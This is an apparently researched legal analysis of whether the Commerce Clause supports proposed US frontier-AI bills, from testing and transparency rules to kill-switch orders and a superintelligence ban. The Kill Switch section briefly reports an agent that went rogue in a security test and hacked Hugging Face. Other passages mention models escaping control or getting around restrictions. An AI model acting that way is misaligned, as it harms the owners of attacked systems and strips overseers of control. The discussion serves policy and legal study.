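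A developer would meet the bill's condition by taking part in the testing and handing over materials. The Department would test systems for the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", a category that includes loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, and give the developer a formal report. The developer could release the model even after a bad report. Congress would be demanding information from sellers, which is a familiar form of business regulation.

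Obernolte and Trahan's draft would also require developers to disclose information. A frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model would have to publish a report, no later than the model's release, on its intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion in property, through a model's help with weapons, autonomous crime or escape from control. Publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification and so require a new report.

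Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and twice a year have a federally licensed organization audit their compliance and judge whether the framework is adequate. A developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Those rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them.

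The draft's definitions, transparency rules and audit duties contain no language tying them to interstate commerce. Its table of contents also lists no section of congressional findings, another of the considerations in *Morrison*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill does open with a statement that AI poses risks to economic competitiveness and to "healthy labor and other markets".

The lack of a jurisdictional element does not necessarily make the draft unconstitutional, since the loan-sharking law in *Perez* was upheld without one. The draft's revenue threshold partly serves the same purpose by excluding hobbyists and small laboratories. But it is an imperfect substitute because it counts revenue from any source. A university could pass $50 million on tuition and research grants and become a frontier developer without ever selling a model.

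The federal draft also adds a revenue threshold for frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists it among the changes after comparing the draft with frontier model laws in California and New York and an Illinois bill then awaiting signature. States do not need such a threshold because their police power does not depend on a link to commerce.

The draft would also bar certain state laws for three years. The Forum described the bar as aimed at laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the idea had already brought Trahan "significant pushback". The provision restricts state governments and does not itself regulate any private act, so it raises separate questions about federal power over the states.

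### Keeping a model

Neither the Risk Evaluation Act nor the draft forbids keeping a copy of a model. But Hawley and Blumenthal defined a developer to include anyone who merely owns a system. A business that downloaded a large enough open-weight model and used it to serve customers in several states would apparently have to join the federal program, even though it had trained nothing. A person who ran the same model at home for private purposes probably would not, and only the jurisdictional element in the definition separates the two cases.

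Sanders and Casar's bill goes much further. Stan reported that it defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill also covers systems with a "precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), reported that the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own organization.

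The listed traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in September that existing models could do both, and Reason concluded that the bill would outlaw the frontier systems that companies sell today. If the sponsors are right about the models, that conclusion follows from the wording, and the ban would also apply to anyone who had a copy of such a model.

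The penalties are criminal and cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their proposal, Sanders and Casar set a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compared these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They wrote that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent systems, and mentioned no link with interstate commerce. A summary that short could easily omit a jurisdictional element that the bill contains. If the bill has none, its ban on possession would have the same basic form as the law in *Lopez*.

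### Incidents, shutdown orders and harm

Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI announced that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test and set off a hack of Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm. The only threshold on record, more than $100 million in development costs, comes from Enterprise DNA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a vendor's summary of Roll Call's reporting.

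The bill provides for intervention in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The model's behavior would prompt the order, but the company running the model would have to obey it. That distinction could matter a good deal in court, because a rogue agent's break-in, considered alone, may resemble the violence in *Morrison*, while an order to take a commercial service offline resembles a product recall. If the bill has no jurisdictional element, the government would have to rely on the substantial effects test. A cost threshold of $100 million would help the government meet that test, because hardly anyone spends that much on a model without intending to make money from it.

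Obernolte and Trahan would require a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Critical incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights, failure of measures meant to limit its risks, and loss of control over it. The duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Congress has long required businesses to keep and supply records, as Scalia noted in *Raich*.

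A company probably could not escape these duties by arguing, as the uninsured did in the health insurance case, that Congress may not order people to act. Each duty falls on someone who has already started to build or run a model.

These proposals largely leave out compensation for people harmed by AI. Neither Hawley and Blumenthal's bill nor the draft's transparency and audit rules would give an injured person a right to sue. Violators of either would pay penalties to the government, whether or not a model had hurt anyone. A federal right to damages for harm caused by an AI system would be the proposal closest in form to the law struck down in *Morrison*.

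### The proposals by regulated act

Several bills regulate more than one act and so have more than one row. A court would judge each act separately, so a blank threshold or a missing element in one row may not matter in another.

| Bill | Regulated act | Covered persons | Jurisdictional element | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Building or owning a system without joining federal testing | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Yes: "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" | Introduced September 2025, referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
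| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Releasing a system or selling access before complying | The same developers | Yes, in the same words | As above |
| Great American AI Act | Releasing a model without a public report; failing to report incidents | Entities that trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations and have over $50 million in revenue | None | Discussion draft, released June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Operating without a published safety framework and outside audits | The same entities, if revenue exceeds $500 million | None | As above |
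| Great American AI Act | State laws aimed at model development | State governments | Not applicable | As above |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running a model without the means to shut it down; disobeying a shutdown order | Developers of the most powerful systems, reportedly those costing over $100 million | Unconfirmed | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Training during the pause; later, building or selling without a charter | Developers of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | None in the sponsors' summary | Introduced September 2026 |
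| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait | Any person | None in the sponsors' summary | As above |

The AI Kill Switch Act and the developer provisions of the Great American AI Act appear to regulate firms. They cover companies based on how much they earn or spend, and impose duties on the products and services those companies run. The Risk Evaluation Act belongs in the same group, although it has no revenue floor and could reach an individual who published a large model for free. In that case, the jurisdictional element would have to supply the connection to interstate commerce that a revenue test supplies in the draft.

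The pause and the charter rule in Sanders and Casar's bill are harder to classify. The pause forbids an act outright, even for people who have nothing to sell. But few people outside companies could pay for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, and the charter rule is a license to do business. Whether training is itself economic activity matters more for the pause than for any other row in the table.

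Only the last row looks like a ban on conduct as such. It covers any person, sets no minimum size or revenue, and applies whether or not anyone has bought, sold or offered anything. Funding is an exception, since paying for a project is a transaction. Possession, the act at issue in *Lopez*, is the furthest from a transaction. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, would be a priority in the new Congress. A bill that banned the practice outright would also belong in this row, because it would forbid a way of doing research regardless of who did it or whether it led to a product.

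## Are training and selling a frontier model economic activity?

Most people who call for federal rules on AI assume the answer is yes. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, told a House subcommittee that frontier models fall "squarely and exclusively" under the national government. He reasoned that the founders gave Washington sole charge of matters essential to the country's economic and political stability, and that AI had made biological weapons easier to build. He would leave states in control of how people use AI inside their borders. For the general principle he cited an article by Robert Cooter and Neil Siegel, who read the list in Article I, section 8 as covering problems that the states cannot solve separately. The Supreme Court has never adopted that reading as a test.

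Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), members of the policy staff at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reached a similar conclusion using the dormant Commerce Clause. Under that doctrine, courts strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has done nothing. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, they argued that Congress should govern the national AI market and that several state bills went too far. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that also treated AI development as inherently interstate and asked Congress to override state laws on it.

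Neither Frazier nor Perault and Ramaswamy discuss *Lopez* or *Morrison*, and the White House framework states its view without arguing for it. The omission is understandable, since all of them were arguing against state laws and hardly anyone on the other side denies that Congress could act. But the gravity of the threat does not answer *Lopez*, because the majority there accepted that guns in schools were a serious problem and still held that the commerce power did not reach them. The relevant question is whether the regulated conduct is economic. No court has decided that for AI training, so the answer rests on analogy with older cases.

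### Making a product for sale

Selling access to a frontier model is clearly economic activity. Customers in every state pay by subscription or by use, and buying and selling across state lines is commerce even under the narrow founding-era definition that Justice Thomas prefers. The dispute is about training, which happens before any sale and can happen within one state.

The definition in *Raich* covers "production", and training a frontier model looks like production in the ordinary sense. A developer hires engineers, buys or rents chips, pays for electricity and ends up with a product for a national market. A developer who argued that training is a local act that precedes commerce would be relying on the distinction between production and commerce that once protected the sugar refiners. The Court abandoned that distinction long ago.

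Training a frontier model is expensive. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier called training two versions of a frontier model "a billion dollar undertaking", or roughly half a billion dollars each, and wrote that a single run may last several months. In his testimony he cited Ben Cottier and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff were the biggest expenses, while energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the cost. Supplying the chips and data centers is an industry in itself. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported about $115 billion in data center revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, and its sales have grown since. In spring 2025, the data center builder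 Crusoe announced plans for a campus in Abilene, Texas, with 1.2 gigawatts of power, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

Spending alone does not make conduct economic. Someone had bought the gun in *Lopez*, and according to the Fifth Circuit's opinion, Lopez expected $40 for delivering it. The Supreme Court still treated the crime as non-economic because the statute punished possession whether or not money changed hands. The better argument for federal power is that training produces something people buy. The figures help mainly by showing how big that market is.

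The low cost of copying a model and the fact that most customers pay only for access to it seem like weak grounds for a challenger to argue that a model is not a commodity. The Court has treated insurance sold across state lines as commerce since 1944, and the loans in *Perez* were also intangible.

### One training run and Filburn's wheat

*Lopez* and *Morrison* restrict aggregation, so they pose much less of a threat to a law that doesn't depend on it. In the health insurance case, Roberts wrote that the commerce power includes activities that substantially affect commerce "only when aggregated with similar activities of others". This wording implies that some activities have a substantial effect by themselves, and a frontier training run may well be one of them.

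Filburn's 239 extra bushels were worth about $277 at the supported price of $1.16 a bushel. Consumer prices have risen roughly 22-fold since 1941, so they would be worth about $6,100 today. Dividing another sum by $6,100 shows how many times larger it is than the value of Filburn's excess crop.

| Act | Approximate value today | Number of Filburns |
|---|---|---|
| Filburn's extra wheat | $6,100 | 1 |
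| A model at the cost threshold reported for the AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million | 16,000 |
| One frontier training run, at half of Frazier's billion | $500 million | 82,000 |
| The same extra wheat from 100,000 farmers | $610 million | 100,000 |

By this estimate, a single run comes close to the surplus of the 100,000 farmers in the earlier hypothetical. The comparison is rough because it sets spending on inputs against the value of a crop, and the economy has grown a great deal since 1941. As a share of national output, a half-billion-dollar run today equals the surplus of only about 7,500 farmers like Filburn. But the Court has never put a dollar figure on "substantial", and by either measure a run is far larger than the surplus of one farmer feeding his own animals.

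*Jones & Laughlin*, a 1937 labor case, is a precedent for judging one large enterprise by itself. The government had ordered the country's fourth-largest steelmaker to take back ten workers it had dismissed at a Pennsylvania plant. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes considered what a stoppage at that company would do, given its mines, ships and customers in many states, rather than adding up possible strikes across the steel industry. He wrote that the effect "would be immediate and might be catastrophic".

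The government could argue that a single training run is large enough to substantially affect the national economy by itself. Because courts may aggregate economic activity, the government would need this argument only if a judge decided that training was research and not production. Whether it would work then is unsettled. The gun possession in *Lopez* and the assault in *Morrison* were each too small to matter to the national economy alone, so the Court did not have to decide whether Congress can regulate a non-economic act that is large enough. The argument also gets weaker over time, because most of the bills count arithmetic operations and the price of 10²⁶ operations falls with each generation of chips.

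### Does it matter that the law is about safety?

Frontier AI bills are mostly about preventing disasters, so a developer could object that public safety falls under the states' police power. Two Supreme Court decisions answer most of that objection.

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 required coal companies to restore the land after strip mining. An association of Virginia coal producers argued that Congress was regulating land use, a local matter. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that coal is a commodity that moves in interstate commerce, and that Congress could rationally find that mining it affects that commerce. Congress had also found that without national standards, competition among coal sellers would press states to weaken their own. In a companion case, the Court upheld the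 Act's farmland rules even though a judge in Indiana had pointed out that mining disturbed only 0.006 percent of the nation's prime farmland each year.

A model developer is much like a coal operator. It makes a product for a national market in a way that may harm people who never buy it, and a state that imposes strict rules may worry about losing the industry to a neighbor. Rehnquist agreed only with the result in *Hodel*, because he thought the Court should have required a substantial effect on interstate commerce. When he wrote that requirement into *Lopez* fourteen years later, he cited *Hodel* as a case of economic activity that Congress could regulate, so the decision survived the change in doctrine.

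The other case is *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964). The motel had 216 rooms near two interstate highways, advertised nationally and drew about three quarters of its guests from outside Georgia. It refused to rent rooms to Black travelers. The justices recognized that Congress saw discrimination as a moral wrong when it passed the Civil Rights Act, but held that this did not weaken the evidence that discrimination obstructed interstate travel. By the same reasoning, a law on frontier models would not fail just because its sponsors were concerned with human survival rather than prices.

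A good motive also does not give Congress power under the Commerce Clause. The school gun ban had as respectable a motive as any law, but the Court struck it down in Lopez. The coal operators in Hodel and the motel in Heart of Atlanta lost their challenges because they ran businesses.

### The Corporate Transparency Act

The most useful recent ruling concerns the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law that requires companies to tell the Treasury who owns or controls them, so that criminals can't hide behind shell companies. The Treasury estimated that the Act covered 32.6 million existing entities. A small-business association and one of its members, Isaac Winkles, sued to have the whole Act struck down.

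They won at first. In *National Small Business United v. Yellen* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama noted that the Act applied to entities "created by the filing of a document" with a state office and did not contain the word "commerce". People form companies for any lawful purpose, and some of those companies never trade. The government conceded that the commerce power did not reach the filing itself, so it relied on what companies do afterwards. The judge disagreed. Citing the health insurance case, he held that Congress may anticipate the effects of an economic activity but not the activity itself. He described incorporation as an "isolated, discrete" act, like carrying a gun into a school.

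He also rejected the comprehensive scheme argument. In his view, the Act had a single, non-economic subject. A 2016 Treasury rule already required banks to collect nearly the same information, so he reasoned that not requiring it from companies would not open a gaping hole in the law against money laundering.

An AI developer could adapt much of this. Training comes before any sale, and some models never reach a customer. If Congress regulates people who train models because most of them will later sell something, it arguably regulates commerce that has not happened yet.

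On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit reversed in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. Writing for a three-judge panel, Brasher (2025) assumed that incorporation might not be commercial but held that the Act did not regulate it. The incorporation filing only identified who had to report. Companies that had existed for decades had to keep their reports current, as did companies formed abroad and registered in the United States. In his account, Congress had regulated the anonymous operation of companies.

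Brasher reasoned that this was economic because companies are "commercial by their very nature" and people set them up to pool money and make profits. He compared maintaining one to Filburn's growing wheat and Perez's lending money. The plaintiffs' own evidence supported his view. Winkles's two companies had annual sales of about $8 million and $5 million, and neither he nor the association named a single covered company that did no business. Brasher added that neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit had ever suggested that an economic regulation needs a jurisdictional element, and that the Act did not force anyone into commerce as the insurance requirement had. Once he had classed the activity as economic, he deferred to Congress's finding that anonymous companies, taken together, substantially affect interstate commerce.

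The plaintiffs offered hypothetical companies that operated entirely within one state. Brasher answered that "some edge cases" do not help in a facial challenge, and that such a company could bring its own as-applied challenge to the Act.

On the main point, a law on frontier training should be easier to defend than the Transparency Act. Filing incorporation papers costs little and creates only a legal entity, which may sit idle for years. A training run at the scale in the bills uses purchased chips and paid labor from the first day, so Congress would not have to rely on future commerce to regulate it. The Transparency Act was safer in one respect, because Congress had exempted nonprofits and many inactive companies, and Brasher treated these exemptions as further evidence that the Act was aimed at business. An AI statute that covered everyone who trained a model for any reason would lack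 that support. The $50 million revenue floor in Obernolte and Trahan's draft would provide some of it.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. West Virginia and 24 other states urged the Supreme Court to take the case, and Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up* quoted their complaint that the Eleventh Circuit had "placed every state-chartered entity in America within Congress's reach". The Court declined that petition and another on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). A refusal to hear a case does not decide its merits, and the government had given the justices a reason to decline this one by arguing that a rule freeing Americans from the reporting duty might make the dispute moot, MLex's *New rule may render Corporate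 Transparency Act case moot* reported.

The second petition came from a Texas case in which a federal judge had ruled against the Act, according to the challengers' lawyers in CIR's *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Blanche*. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025) notes that other challenges have had mixed results. The Eleventh Circuit's opinion is good authority, but the point is contested.

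### Toads and cave spiders

The two Alabama opinions agree on most of the law but disagree about what Congress had regulated, which a court can usually describe in more than one way. Two federal appeals courts faced the same problem within a week of each other in 2003, in cases about the Endangered Species Act, which forbids anyone to "take" (kill, harm or harass) a protected animal.

CP&DR, a planning newsletter, reported that Rancho Viejo, a real estate company, wanted to build 280 homes on a 202-acre site in San Diego County and to dig fill for them from land that included part of a streambed. The Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the plan would probably jeopardize the arroyo toad. The company argued that Congress had no power to protect a toad living in one state. Garland (2003), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Rancho Viejo v. Norton*, upheld the restriction by treating the building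 project as the regulated activity, and had no doubt that "costly commercial developments" affect interstate commerce. The trial judge, Huvelle (2002), had also taken construction to be the regulated activity. When the company went to the Supreme Court, the government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, by Clement, Sansonetti and colleagues, also described the law as placing "restrictions on commercial development activities".

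John Roberts, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and now Chief Justice, thought the full court should rehear the case. Roberts (2003) objected that the panel had asked whether the regulation substantially affected interstate commerce, instead of whether the regulated activity did. On his reading, the panel had upheld the Act because it interfered with a commercial development, even though the incidental taking of toads was clearly not commerce. He did not say the restriction was invalid, and suggested that the court might find a better ground for upholding it.

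In *GDF Realty Investments v. Norton* (2003), developers wanted to build on land near Austin, Texas, where six protected species of cave animals lived underground. The Fifth Circuit refused to count the planned buildings when deciding whether the Endangered Species Act was regulating economic activity. It reasoned that the Act forbids killing the animals for any reason, so the regulated activity was the killing, and that looking to the developers' business instead would let Congress regulate almost anything a company does. Harm to the cave species alone had a negligible effect on commerce. But the court upheld the Act because it found that protecting all listed species was an economic regulatory scheme, which would be undermined if the government had to show an effect on commerce for each species separately.

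Both developers lost, so the choice of description made no difference to them. It might to an AI company.

Suppose Congress required testing by anyone who trains a model using more than a set number of operations. Under Garland's approach, a court would look at the company's commercial project and uphold the law. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, it would look at the activity named in the statute, which is training, and would uphold the law if training is production. *Hodel* is similar because Congress had named mining itself, which is a business under either approach.

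Sanders and Casar propose that Congress forbid anyone to create a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. That wording describes a danger, and it would apply equally to a company, a university or a person with a grudge. Under Garland's approach, the commerce power would still support enforcing the ban against a company with paying customers. The Fifth Circuit's approach would disregard those customers, as the court disregarded the planned houses in the Texas case. The government would then have to show that creating such a system is itself economic activity, or that the ban is an essential part of a larger regulation of the AI market. The second argument is plausible if Congress passes the ban together with licensing and testing rules, but much less so if it passes the ban alone.

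Roberts's objection fits *Lopez* well, since the $40 promised to Lopez made no difference to the result. It fits *Taylor* less well, because the Court there looked beyond the robbery to the drug trade. A careful drafter would not rely on either approach and would impose the duties on people who produce or sell models.

### Internal models, universities and small experiments

A company might train a model and never let outsiders use it, perhaps because it is too dangerous to release or too valuable to share. Filburn also consumed part of what he produced, but he had a stronger argument than the developer does that his activity was beyond the commerce power. The developer uses the model to write code, run experiments or train smaller models that it does sell, and each of those uses replaces labor or software it would otherwise have to buy. Jones & Laughlin mined much of the ore for its own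 steel mills, and nobody thought this put the mines outside commerce.

A commercial laboratory that trains a model only for internal use is probably engaged in economic activity, though no court has said so about software that a company keeps to itself. The developer's best reply is that the *Raich* definition concerns commodities with an established market, and a model stronger than anything on sale has no market yet. But there is already a market for the work the model does.

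Nonprofit status does little to take a developer outside the commerce power. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a nonprofit summer camp in Maine that drew about 95 percent of its campers from other states challenged a state tax rule favoring charities that served local people. The Court ruled for the camp, reasoning that an enterprise's nonprofit character is no reason to exclude it from either Congress's commerce power or the Commerce Clause's limit on the states. The ruling also bears on what Perault and Ramaswamy want, because if AI development is commerce when a company challenges a state law, it is also commerce when Congress regulates it strictly.

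Giving a model away does not clearly put it beyond the commerce power either. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that all the leading models come in free versions and that an open-source developer cannot keep its model out of any particular state. They were criticizing state regulation, but their point supports federal regulation at least as much. A free model competes nationally with paid ones, and anyone who downloads it may buy less from other developers. The Court had the same concern about Filburn making bread from his own wheat.

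A university that trains a large model on research grants, publishes the results and charges no one is a harder case. The government could point to the spending on wages and rented chips, but that comes close to an argument the Court rejected in *Lopez*, where the majority refused to treat what happens in schools as commercial even though schools spend heavily. The stronger argument is again about the product. If the university releases a model that people use in place of a commercial one, it has produced something with an interstate market. If it trains a model to study how training works and then deletes it, the government must rely mostly on the spending, and the outcome is much less certain.

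Some research is far below any commercial scale. A doctoral student might rent a single machine for a weekend to test whether a small model can improve its own training method, spending a few hundred dollars and making nothing anyone would buy. Her experiment does not affect interstate commerce by itself, and her model is no substitute for a frontier one, so the single-run argument and the analogy with wheat are both weak here.

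Her chances would depend on the statute. If Congress regulated the training of AI models in general, she would be one of Brasher's edge cases. She could bring her own challenge but would be unlikely to win. The rule in *Perez* against exempting trivial cases would count against her, and Brasher himself quoted a passage from *Lopez* that makes the same point. She would have to persuade a judge that small experiments are a different class from commercial training, as Raich and Monson tried to do with medical marijuana.

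If Congress instead banned a research technique, as a bill against recursive self-improvement might, a researcher running small experiments with it would be a typical offender, as would every laboratory that used it. The government could no longer rely on the commercial character of the regulated class, because the class would be defined by a research method. It would have to show that using the technique is itself economic activity, or that exempting small experiments would undercut a broader regulation of AI companies.

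## Do cross-border networks, chips and cloud services avoid the aggregation limit?

A researcher running a small AI experiment will usually rent a machine from a cloud company, log in over the internet and use chips that came from Taiwan. The experiment may not be economic activity, but Congress doesn't have to show that it is if it regulates the researcher's use of the network rather than the experiment itself. The limit on adding up local acts does not apply to Congress's power over the channels and instrumentalities of interstate commerce, or over things moving between states.

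But the statute has to regulate one of those things. Most guns in Texas come from outside the state, and Lopez still won because Congress had not made a link to interstate commerce part of the crime.

### Closing the channels

Congress can keep a product out of interstate trade for reasons that have little to do with trade. In 1903 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on carrying lottery tickets across state lines, although Congress objected to the gambling. In *Darby*, the 1941 wage case that Scalia relied on in *Raich*, the Court let Congress bar interstate shipment of lumber produced by workers paid less than the federal minimum wage. It also upheld the wage rule itself as a reasonable way to enforce that bar.

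By analogy, Congress could forbid anyone to send a model's weights to another state, or to sell access to the model there, unless the developer had tested it first. A court would not need to decide whether training is production or research. Such a law would govern training only indirectly, because a developer who never sent weights or sold access out of state could ignore it.

The power over instrumentalities also covers some purely local conduct. In a 1914 case, railroads charged less for hauls within Texas than for comparable hauls into Texas from Shreveport, Louisiana. The Court let federal regulators correct the Texas rates because they put interstate traffic at a disadvantage. Congress could probably also protect the networks that carry AI services against local threats. It is less clear whether Congress can regulate everything people do on a network, and most of the recent litigation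 concerns that question.

### Where frontier AI crosses a state line

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most leading AI chips in Taiwan, so the chips reach American data centers through foreign commerce. A little of this production is moving to the United States. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, though TSMC still did the advanced packaging in Taiwan at that point.

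Training increasingly spans several sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centers at once, but did not name the states. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that its new data center in Atlanta would work with another in Wisconsin, some 700 miles away, as a single system for training models. During such a run, the machines constantly exchange partial results over fiber that crosses several states, which is a very clear use of an interstate channel.

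Elon Musk's company xAI operates across a state line over a much shorter distance. It trains models in Memphis, Tennessee, and in 2025 it began powering one of its data centers there with gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. In January 2026 Mississippi's governor announced that xAI would also spend more than $20 billion on a data center in Southaven.

Other sites have weaker physical links to interstate commerce. Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, is on the main Texas grid, which is largely outside federal rate regulation because its power does not flow in interstate commerce. If a company trained a model there with local staff, the chips might be the only part of the run that had crossed a border. In practice, engineers log in from other states, and companies send the finished weights to data centers around the country.

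### How courts treat the internet

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, protects any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court remarked that the Act's ban on taking information covers, at a minimum, every computer that connects to the internet. Nobody in that case disputed Congress's power to regulate that broadly.

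Defendants have challenged federal power over computer crimes in the appeals courts and lost. John Trotter, a former Salvation Army employee, broke into the charity's network and argued that its computers were not part of commerce. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in 2007 because the computers were connected to the internet, and it required no further link to commerce. Rajib Mitra jammed the police radio system in Madison, Wisconsin, from inside the city. The Seventh Circuit affirmed his conviction in 2005, and Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that Congress may protect a computer used in interstate commerce even from "a local hammer blow".

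Trotter and Mitra attacked other people's computers, so their cases fit the traditional power to protect an instrumentality. A law on training would instead regulate what developers do with their own machines. To defend such a law, the government would look to cases on misuse of the network. In 2004 the Eleventh Circuit called the internet an instrumentality of interstate commerce in the case of a man who used it to seek sex with a minor. It held that Congress may stop people from using the internet for harmful ends even when the harm stays mostly in one state. Courts have also classed the internet as a channel, as the Tenth Circuit noted in *United States v. Chavarria* (2025).

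The Supreme Court has never ruled on the constitutional question. Under the appeals decisions, however, Congress can simply write a law that punishes or regulates anyone who "uses any facility of interstate commerce" to do the prohibited thing. A researcher who trains a model on a rented cloud machine has used such a facility under those decisions, whatever the purpose.

### Two statutes that were too narrow

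Prosecutors must still prove the interstate movement that a statute's wording requires. They charged William Schaefer with receiving and possessing child sexual abuse images that had moved "in interstate commerce", and showed that he had used the internet, but not where the images had come from. Judge Jerome Holmes of the Tenth Circuit reversed the convictions in *United States v. Schaefer* (2007), because a website's server may be in the same state as the person who visits it. MacLean's *Internet Not Always Interstate* (2007) reported that two other circuits had simply assumed that a connection to a web server always moves data between states.

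Holmes was right about the engineering. Cloud companies put servers near their customers, so a business in northern Virginia may well get its AI service from a data center in the same county.

His decision interpreted a statute and did not limit Congress's power. A law review note, Stafford (2010), quotes the opinion's explanation that Congress had chosen "in commerce" over broader phrases such as "affecting commerce". Thirteen months after the ruling, *Public Law 110-358* (2008) extended the offenses to images sent by "any means or facility of interstate or foreign commerce". Prosecutors who use the older phrase must still prove that the images moved between states. In a non-binding July order in Daniel Kroeker's case, the Tenth Circuit (2025) repeated that proof of internet use does not show such movement.

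A second case is closer to AI. On his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs in 2009, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of code from the bank's high-speed trading system to a server in Germany. A jury convicted him under a trade secrets law that covered products "produced for or placed in" interstate commerce. The Second Circuit reversed in 2012. Although Goldman used the system to trade on national markets, the court concluded that it was not produced for commerce because the bank had never meant to sell or license it, and its value depended on secrecy. Later that year Congress amended the law to cover a product or service "used in or intended for use in" interstate commerce.

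The Aleynikov decision would help a company argue that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not cover a model it keeps for its own researchers. But the bill's phrase, "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", is broader than the one that did not cover Aleynikov's conduct, because a company can use a model in its interstate business without selling it.

### Objects that once crossed a border

Some federal laws require only that an object was once in interstate commerce. The leading case is *Scarborough v. United States* (1977), which arose under the felon-in-possession law that prosecutors had failed to enforce in a 1971 case. Police found four guns in the bedroom of Scarborough, a convicted felon, and the government proved that the guns had travelled between states before he had them. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that Congress required only that a gun had been in interstate commerce "at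 some time". The justices were interpreting the statute and did not decide whether Congress had the power to pass it.

Congress used the same method to repair the law the Supreme Court struck down in *Lopez*. Since 1996 the Gun-Free School Zones Act has applied only to a gun that "has moved in or that otherwise affects" interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors can usually meet this requirement by proving that the gun was made in another state. The Eighth and Ninth Circuits have upheld the rewritten Act, which forbids nearly the same conduct as the old one.

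Justice Thomas thinks this makes *Lopez* meaningless. He dissented in 2011 when the Court declined to hear *Alderman v. United States*, about a felon who had possessed a bulletproof vest made in another state. Scalia joined nearly all of his opinion. Thomas objected that lower courts had turned *Scarborough*, which interpreted a statute, into a constitutional rule that let Congress ban possession of anything that had ever crossed a state line. The government had conceded in the appeals court that this included french fries. Thomas also cited appeals judge Edward Becker's hypothetical of a federal case against a boy in Youngstown, Ohio, for stealing a Hershey's Kiss that had come from Pennsylvania.

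Lower courts answer Thomas mainly by pointing out that the Supreme Court has never overruled *Scarborough*. Defendants still bring these challenges. According to Reason's *Commerce Clause Archives*, Curtis Squire is challenging his gun conviction in the Fifth Circuit on the ground that the commerce power does not let Congress ban local, noncommercial conduct.

For AI, the obvious object to consider is the chip. Courthouse News reported that Judge Michael Hawkins, in a Ninth Circuit kidnapping appeal, reasoned that a car in Arizona "had to come from interstate commerce" because nobody builds gasoline cars there. Nearly every AI chip in the country could meet the same test, even one made at the Phoenix plant, if it was packaged in Taiwan.

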